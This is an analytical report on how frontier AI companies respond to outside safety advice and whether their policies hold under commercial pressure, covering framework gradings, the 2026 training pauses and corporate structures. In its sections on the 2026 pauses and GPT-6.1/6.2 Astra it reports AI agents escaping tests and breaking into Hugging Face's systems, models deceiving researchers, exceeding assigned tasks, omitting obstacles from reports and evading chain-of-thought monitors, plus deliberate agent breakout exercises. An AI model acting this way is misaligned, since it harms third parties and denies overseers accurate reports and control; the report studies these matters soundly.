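One practice is a small sample, but several groups have assessed many practices at once. Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 companies on the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, compares the published frameworks with risk management in older industries. SaferAI is a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel graded safety practice as a whole for the institute's Summer 2026 index. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya for PAI, reviews what developers disclose about their models' effects after release.

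| Subject | What the graders assessed | Evidence | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 companies, 30 indicators | Companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024 | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| Safety frameworks | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | The text of the frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Safety practice as a whole | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Public material up to 3 June 2026; survey answers from five companies | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |
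| Effects after release | Four documentation practices | A review of current practice, after working groups and a workshop | No ranking | No ranking |

The scales are not comparable. OpenAI got 83.3% for keeping its White House commitments but only a C in the index. This is partly because Wang and colleagues scored leniently. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point whenever a company's documents showed it had taken a suitable step. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation. The wording of the commitments was also so loose that the two graders, working separately, agreed on only 363 of 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

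Stelling and colleagues set a much higher bar, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and they say that low scores may be natural for an industry this young. Their criteria build on a 2025 paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos. Some labs wrote their first framework before that paper existed, so a low score doesn't always mean that a company heard the advice and rejected it.

The Future of Life Institute's index partly measures whether companies cooperate with the institute. One indicator rewards them for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. A lab could handle its models carefully and still decline both. The graders also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the graders disagreed.

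### The frameworks that followed Seoul

The clearest change after an outside request is the spread of safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more signed later. Stelling and colleagues count 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) as having frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the summit, so the promise can have led to at most nine of the 12.

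For those nine, the timing suggests that the promise mattered. Signatories had agreed to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published that month. The three would probably not have published so close to the deadline if they had been working to their own schedules.

Signing the promise did not lead every company to publish a full framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, both signed in Seoul, but two years later the Future of Life Institute was still telling them to publish one. It gave the same advice to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed.

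The law may also have caused the more recent changes. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company that improved its framework in 2026 may have been responding to a critic, its own promise or the law, and readers can't tell which from the new text.

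Companies have been slower to take advice about what a framework should say. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Frameworks often hedge the largest decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion, which gives them a good answer to anyone who thinks their criteria are too demanding.

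| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that only copied its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where labs could most easily borrow working arrangements from banks and other industries. It is narrowest in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyse AI risks well.

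### Advice that companies left alone

Some advice was specific, came early and had wide support, yet most companies have not visibly followed it. In 2022, Schuett recommended internal audit and a chief risk officer to the labs, and most of the experts in the 2023 survey agreed. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and that the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic was the only company that described a similar post in detail.

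Companies also disclosed little about how they protect their model weights, despite promising the White House to protect them. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The 17% matches the scores they describe, since three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for 8 of 48 possible points.

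Companies scored only a little better on bounties for reporting flaws, averaging 34.4%, with eight at zero. Brundage and colleagues had recommended these bounties in 2020, and software firms were already used to paying them, so neither novelty nor difficulty explains the low scores very well.

Developers' practices match PAI's advice on collecting information better than its advice on publishing it. PAI's 2023 guidance asked developers to monitor their models after release, report incidents and publish transparency reports. Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies offering models through their own services watch for misuse, and that developers generally give users a way to send feedback, but found little evidence that developers publish summaries of what they learn. Few developers say how people use their models, although Anthropic has published some usage research that others could build on.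 Civil society groups and academics, rather than developers, do much of the research on jobs and the environment.

Pratt and Tanjaya attribute this to several obstacles. There is no standard template for reporting, and the company that trains a model and the app developer can each say that the other should report on it. Privacy rules and contracts restrict what companies can share. Companies also worry about trade secrets and legal scrutiny. A lab that reported how often its chatbot gave harmful medical advice would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it, and competitors that reported nothing would look safer.

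By contrast, companies readily did what helped them sell products or required little of them. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, but only seven showed that a forum they had joined shared information about risks.

Marking AI-generated content had the highest average of any commitment, at 92.2%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. The other eight still averaged 83.9%. Many of them follow an industry standard that they can adopt together without falling behind a rival.

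Companies were least likely to adopt recommendations that would have given someone inside the company a formal role in challenging a decision, or given outsiders evidence to use against the company. This fits the history of outside testing, in which labs give testers access but usually decide for themselves what to do with the results.

### Published documents and actual conduct

These grades can be wrong because the graders mostly read what companies publish. A lab could guard its weights very well but score zero because it says nothing about it, while another could get credit for describing an excellent procedure it never uses. Because the errors can go in both directions, raising or lowering every score wouldn't correct them.

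Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof, since only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish any. They still defend judging companies by what they publish, because the promises were public, the companies say they favour transparency, and a company can raise its score by publishing more. They add that at least one company met each of the indicators on protecting weights, so the others could probably disclose something without helping thieves. Their argument is most convincing for bounties. A bounty that nobody can find attracts no reports, so a lack of public documents is good evidence that a company did not keep that promise.

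Stelling and colleagues also warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. They mainly want to know whether outsiders could hold a company to its framework, and the text is the right thing to grade for that purpose.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring what companies do. Its section on risk assessment covers tests that companies have run rather than those they have promised. Other sections use safety benchmarks, incidents and companies' records on whistleblowing. Its survey answers are weaker evidence because companies described themselves. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers, but it received only a C+. This suggests that outside testing has become a real practice at OpenAI, but that the graders still think it falls well short of what they want.

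Companies can mention AI risk in their annual reports without saying much about it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) found that the share of large American companies listing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, or about one in ten of those that mentioned it, said anything substantive about it. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm.

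These companies mostly buy AI rather than develop it. Neither count covers OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded in those years. The Partnership on AI also reviewed the financial and sustainability reports of 50 of the world's largest companies and concluded that decision-makers need better information about how companies manage AI.

MIT Sloan has described a more useful comparison. After asking experts how worried they were about different AI risks, its researchers planned to examine public documents from influential AI developers and large companies to see whether the companies' responses were in proportion to the experts' concern. A large gap would suggest that companies are ignoring a warning. A close match would be harder to interpret, because companies and experts may be reacting to the same incidents.

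### Evidence that would show causation

Wang and colleagues scored companies in 2024 but had no matching scores from before the White House asked for commitments, so their results can't show how much the companies changed. The six Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signers' business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies the White House approached first.

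Scores from before and after a commitment, for both companies that signed and companies that didn't, would help show whether it changed what companies do. Suppose signatories improve from 40% to 60% while the others improve from 25% to 40%. The signatories gain 20 points, but the others gain 15 without promising anything, so the commitment would account for about 5. This estimate holds only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the commitment. Careful companies may be quicker both to sign and to improve, which would exaggerate the effect. Companies that didn't sign may also copy those that did, which would make it look smaller.

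Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify which actions they would not have taken otherwise. A company would be tempted to claim that every commitment had changed its behaviour, but outsiders could at least check a dated list of changes.

Internal records such as drafts and meeting notes would be better evidence, because they could show whether the people who wrote a policy had read a recommendation and whether they changed anything after reading it. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study of this kind by Kogen, on an index that scores technology companies on users' rights. Kogen read the internal documents of the group behind the index and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The study found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material, which is an effect on the campaigners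 rather than on the companies.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The Future of Life Institute's grades give this only mixed support. The institute had publicly graded both Meta and xAI, but between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of its index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

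The White House Accord offers a better test, because its six signatories have promised internal oversight teams and external auditors by the end of 2026. If all six appoint them within a few weeks of one another, it will be hard to argue that each was about to do so anyway. Researchers had asked for similar arrangements for years and may have helped shape the idea, but the government's request would explain the timing.

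Graders could also test their influence with an experiment. Stelling and colleagues wrote a specific suggestion for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. For a later edition, they could send companies a random half of their new suggestions, hold back the rest for a year, and then check whether companies had adopted more of the ones they received. They might reasonably refuse to withhold useful safety advice for that long. With only twelve companies, one enthusiastic lab could distort the result. The experiment also would not measure the influence of people who move from an institute to a lab.

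## Whether company policies hold under commercial pressure

Companies readily adopt safety practices that require little sacrifice, but it is harder to predict what a lab will do when one of its own rules would delay a product or let a rival get ahead.

Sceptics think a policy that a company can rewrite will last only while following it does little harm to the business. After that, management will change the rule or decide that it doesn't apply. Others think that even voluntary rules are hard to break, because researchers may quit, journalists will write about it and directors may object. Wiblin takes this second view in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He says that pressure on the labs has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it, partly because many of their staff want to do the right thing. He adds that managers fear employees will decide they work for the bad guys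 and leave.

Both sides could agree that a lab keeps a promise when breaking it would hurt the lab more than keeping it, but they disagree about how much breaking it would hurt. A case is therefore useful evidence only if following the policy hurt the lab substantially and the lab had no other good reason to do the same thing.

### OpenAI's board and the departures of 2024

A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that people still dispute what happened, but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

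The crisis is only indirect evidence about safety policy. The directors were not enforcing a rule about dangerous models, and OpenAI did not publish its Preparedness Framework until a month later. But directors who cannot remove a chief executive they no longer trust would probably also struggle to overrule him on a profitable release.

The 2023 crisis also weakens the case for relying on staff to protect a lab's principles, because the staff helped to defeat the board. Engineers who own shares in their employer also have a reason to want it to grow. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the biggest threat to a private AI company's mission may come from the groups around it in the American technology industry, more than from traditional shareholders. It argues that corporate governance tools have failed to prevent "amoral drift" at companies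 like OpenAI and Anthropic, and will continue to fail.

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. One was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had sat on the board that removed Altman. The other, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. In July 2023 it had promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over the next four years, but Fortune reported that the team never got its share. This is one of the sceptics' best cases, because OpenAI needed the same computing power for its products and outsiders had no way to check who was using it.

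The departures did have some effect. The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Within days, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. There is little sign that the publicity also changed how the company released models.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model). He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* (Sharma and Monalisa) reports that some current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his concern. Within days, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. One reason Amodei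 gives is how fast AI had advanced since the summer, though the timing suggests that the resignation may also have played a part.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic weakened its most demanding promise in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it had committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy made that promise conditional, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a "significant lead" over a competitor.

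Anthropic's policy used to require it to stop if a new model could cause a catastrophe and its security was not ready for that model, whatever its rivals were doing. The new wording lets Anthropic continue if another lab is close behind. The promise to stop is therefore weakest in a close race, when Anthropic would be most tempted to continue. It may rarely apply at all, since Amodei says that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

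Anthropic's reason is that less careful rivals might overtake it. If one careful lab stops and nobody else does, companies with weaker safeguards still build the dangerous models, and the careful lab loses some of its influence over the industry. This is a serious argument, and a pause by one company could easily achieve very little.

But every lab can make the same argument. Sharma and Monalisa point out that each company can see itself as responsible even though the race as a whole is irresponsible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to copy its safety practices but also to build more powerful models. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks those practices are far from adequate.

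The timing also supports the sceptics. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in the same month that it said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research. The promise was becoming more likely to restrict the company. In Anthropic's defence, it made the change openly and published the new text. A company that cared nothing for its reputation could have kept the old wording and ignored it. Concern for reputation may do more to stop a lab from secretly breaking a rule than from openly changing it.

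Anthropic also voluntarily gave up some of its lead that spring. According to Tech Trenches' personal blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic began withholding a valuable model in the same month it dropped its promise to pause. The lead is hard to measure, though, and the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own.

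### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident led OpenAI to extend its rules to earlier stages of a model's life. The company now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in a full safety case, before continuing it. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this at the time.

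OpenAI also faced legal pressure when California sued it in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the threat of lawsuits gives OpenAI a reason to be careful apart from its own policy.

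The table lists the main pauses and delays of the second half of 2026.

| Decision | What prompted it | Known cost | Did the written policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for models it meant to release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Partly, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models |
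| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and outside hacking tests in August | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks of that work | No unconditional rule |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Probably for the affected run, less clearly for the rest |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | A later release of its next flagship model | No rule that OpenAI cited |
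| Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January | A higher standard it set for itself | At least six weeks, and staff moved to safety work | No unconditional rule |

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. Some of these let the agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards.

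That cost was probably modest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later on 17 November, and the pause took up about a seventh of that time. Like the August pauses at both companies, it also followed an incident that could hardly be ignored. Pausing after a break-in shows that a lab responds to failure, but a safety framework is supposed to make the lab pause before a failure happens.

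Anthropic's autumn delay is better evidence because Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It put off pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading labs are a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

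Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring, after already moving dozens of others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when the security work is good enough. Meanwhile, it released its products on time, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

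However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. For that reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A training delay affects sales only from the date the finished model would have gone on the market, so any lost sales will be visible only later in 2027, if at all.

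The labs may also gain something from pausing. Grande (2026) reports for Law360 that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their own voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules. A company that wants a say in regulation can use a pause to show that it is responsible. The pause can still be sincere, but this benefit offsets some of what the company loses by pausing.

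### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

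The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better flagship. OpenAI also lost some of what it had spent on GPT-6.1 Astra, though it could reuse much of the research. It still had new products to sell in the meantime, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which it released in late October at half the price of the previous Terra model. OpenAI said that Terra performed as well as GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

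The Preparedness Framework probably did not require OpenAI to shelve the model. Its thresholds are based on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and OpenAI was already selling a model at the highest hacking level. A model that deceives its testers might fail the framework's requirement that safeguards withstand any attempt to undermine them, but OpenAI did not cite that as the reason. In November it said only that it held back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If those standards are stricter than the published framework, OpenAI went further than its policy required.

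It also had a business reason to wait. Companies that give an agent access to their accounts want it to stay within its permissions and report honestly on what it has done, so an agent that does neither is a bad product as well as a safety risk. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weaker evidence that safety policies hold under commercial pressure than it would have been if the model had been excellent for customers and dangerous only to other people.

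OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, raises a further doubt. According to the system card, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these results and credits OpenAI for stating such problems plainly. But honest reporting was one of the two things OpenAI had found lacking in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved. The passages he quotes compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so they do not show how much OpenAI had fixed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

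OpenAI has so far kept only part of Altman's September pledge on embedded evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners but says they do not get the employee-level access that Altman promised. He hopes the agreements are a first step. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which were weaker than Altman's pledge.

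### Corporate structure and stock market listings

The unusual corporate structures of OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to help managers resist commercial pressure, or let someone else stop them if they give in. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines whether these structures work. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI and the public interest, published the study on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

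Lévesque compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, a conventional corporation. OpenAI's structure has changed the most. It began as a non-profit, then added a business that capped investors' profits, and later took its present form. She concludes that all three companies "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interest. They need huge sums to train and run their models, so they depend on investors. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

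If a special corporate structure made a large difference, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave better than Google, an ordinary corporation. But Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic lost its defence work rather than drop its limits on military use, a decision that is hard to describe as favouring short-term profit. Three companies are too few to show whether Anthropic's structure, its founders or its customers explain the difference.

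Amodei gives nearly the opposite account of Anthropic's record. In his essay of 30 November, he says the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though he also admits to many mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. That view fits the evidence better than either of the other accounts.

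Stock market listings could make the pressure worse. In her summary of the study, *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque argues that public companies will have even less incentive to put their mission above profit. But she also thinks a listing gives campaigners new tools, including shareholder activism and the stricter duties securities law places on listed companies.

Anthropic's voting rules limit public shareholders' power to weaken or strengthen its safety policies. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors, and the trust appoints the other four. Outside investors therefore cannot elect a director or pass a safety resolution against the founders' wishes, so activists will probably get more from disclosure rules and lawsuits than from votes. Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder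 for Anthropic to raise money and to keep staff whose pay includes shares.

This arrangement protects the mission only if the founders and trustees want to protect it. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

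Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the public good, but they can still choose profit as long as they can say that they considered both. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the mechanisms in Anthropic's filing leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Public benefit status does let directors weigh other interests against the highest possible return. When Musk offered to buy Twitter, for example, its directors could hardly refuse a price well above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than the price.

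OpenAI's rules are firmer in some respects because it does not control all of them. California and Delaware won 20 concessions from the company before they let it restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, these are promises to state attorneys general, who could object if OpenAI broke them.

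The people who hold these powers may still be reluctant to use them. The foundation owns 26% of the business, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should make him more independent. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so its directors do not yet answer to public shareholders.

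Anthropic's listing has already had one benefit, however. The company disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. It had to tell investors about risks it could otherwise have described more favourably or left out. Securities law may therefore do more to make the labs honest about their safety policies than to make them follow those policies.

### An expensive test

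None of the 2026 pauses clearly shows which of the two views is right. They lasted days or weeks, and most followed an embarrassing incident. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that customers would have noticed, and Anthropic based its delay on a standard it had set itself. In a better test, a written rule would clearly apply, customers would badly want the model, a rival would already be ahead, and following the rule would mean a delay of months.

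OpenAI's rules on AI that improves itself could test whether its policies hold under commercial pressure. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released at the High level for that ability. At the next level, Critical, the framework's rule on halting development would apply. A model that could do much of a lab's research would be extremely valuable, and competitors would be trying to build one too. If OpenAI stopped work on such a model for several months while a rival released a better one, sceptics who expect the policies to give way would have a hard time explaining it. They would be right if OpenAI weakened the rule first, or defined the safeguards so loosely that work barely stopped.

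Part of the answer may come sooner, because OpenAI is already rewriting the framework. Anyone will be able to check whether the new version still requires a halt at Critical and specifies how good the safeguards must be before work resumes.

Anthropic faces a smaller test in January. If its security work is late and a competitor has just released a stronger model, it will have to decide whether to delay pretraining again, this time as a listed company. Outsiders could learn much more from that decision if Anthropic published the standard it is trying to meet and let an independent evaluator confirm when it had done so.
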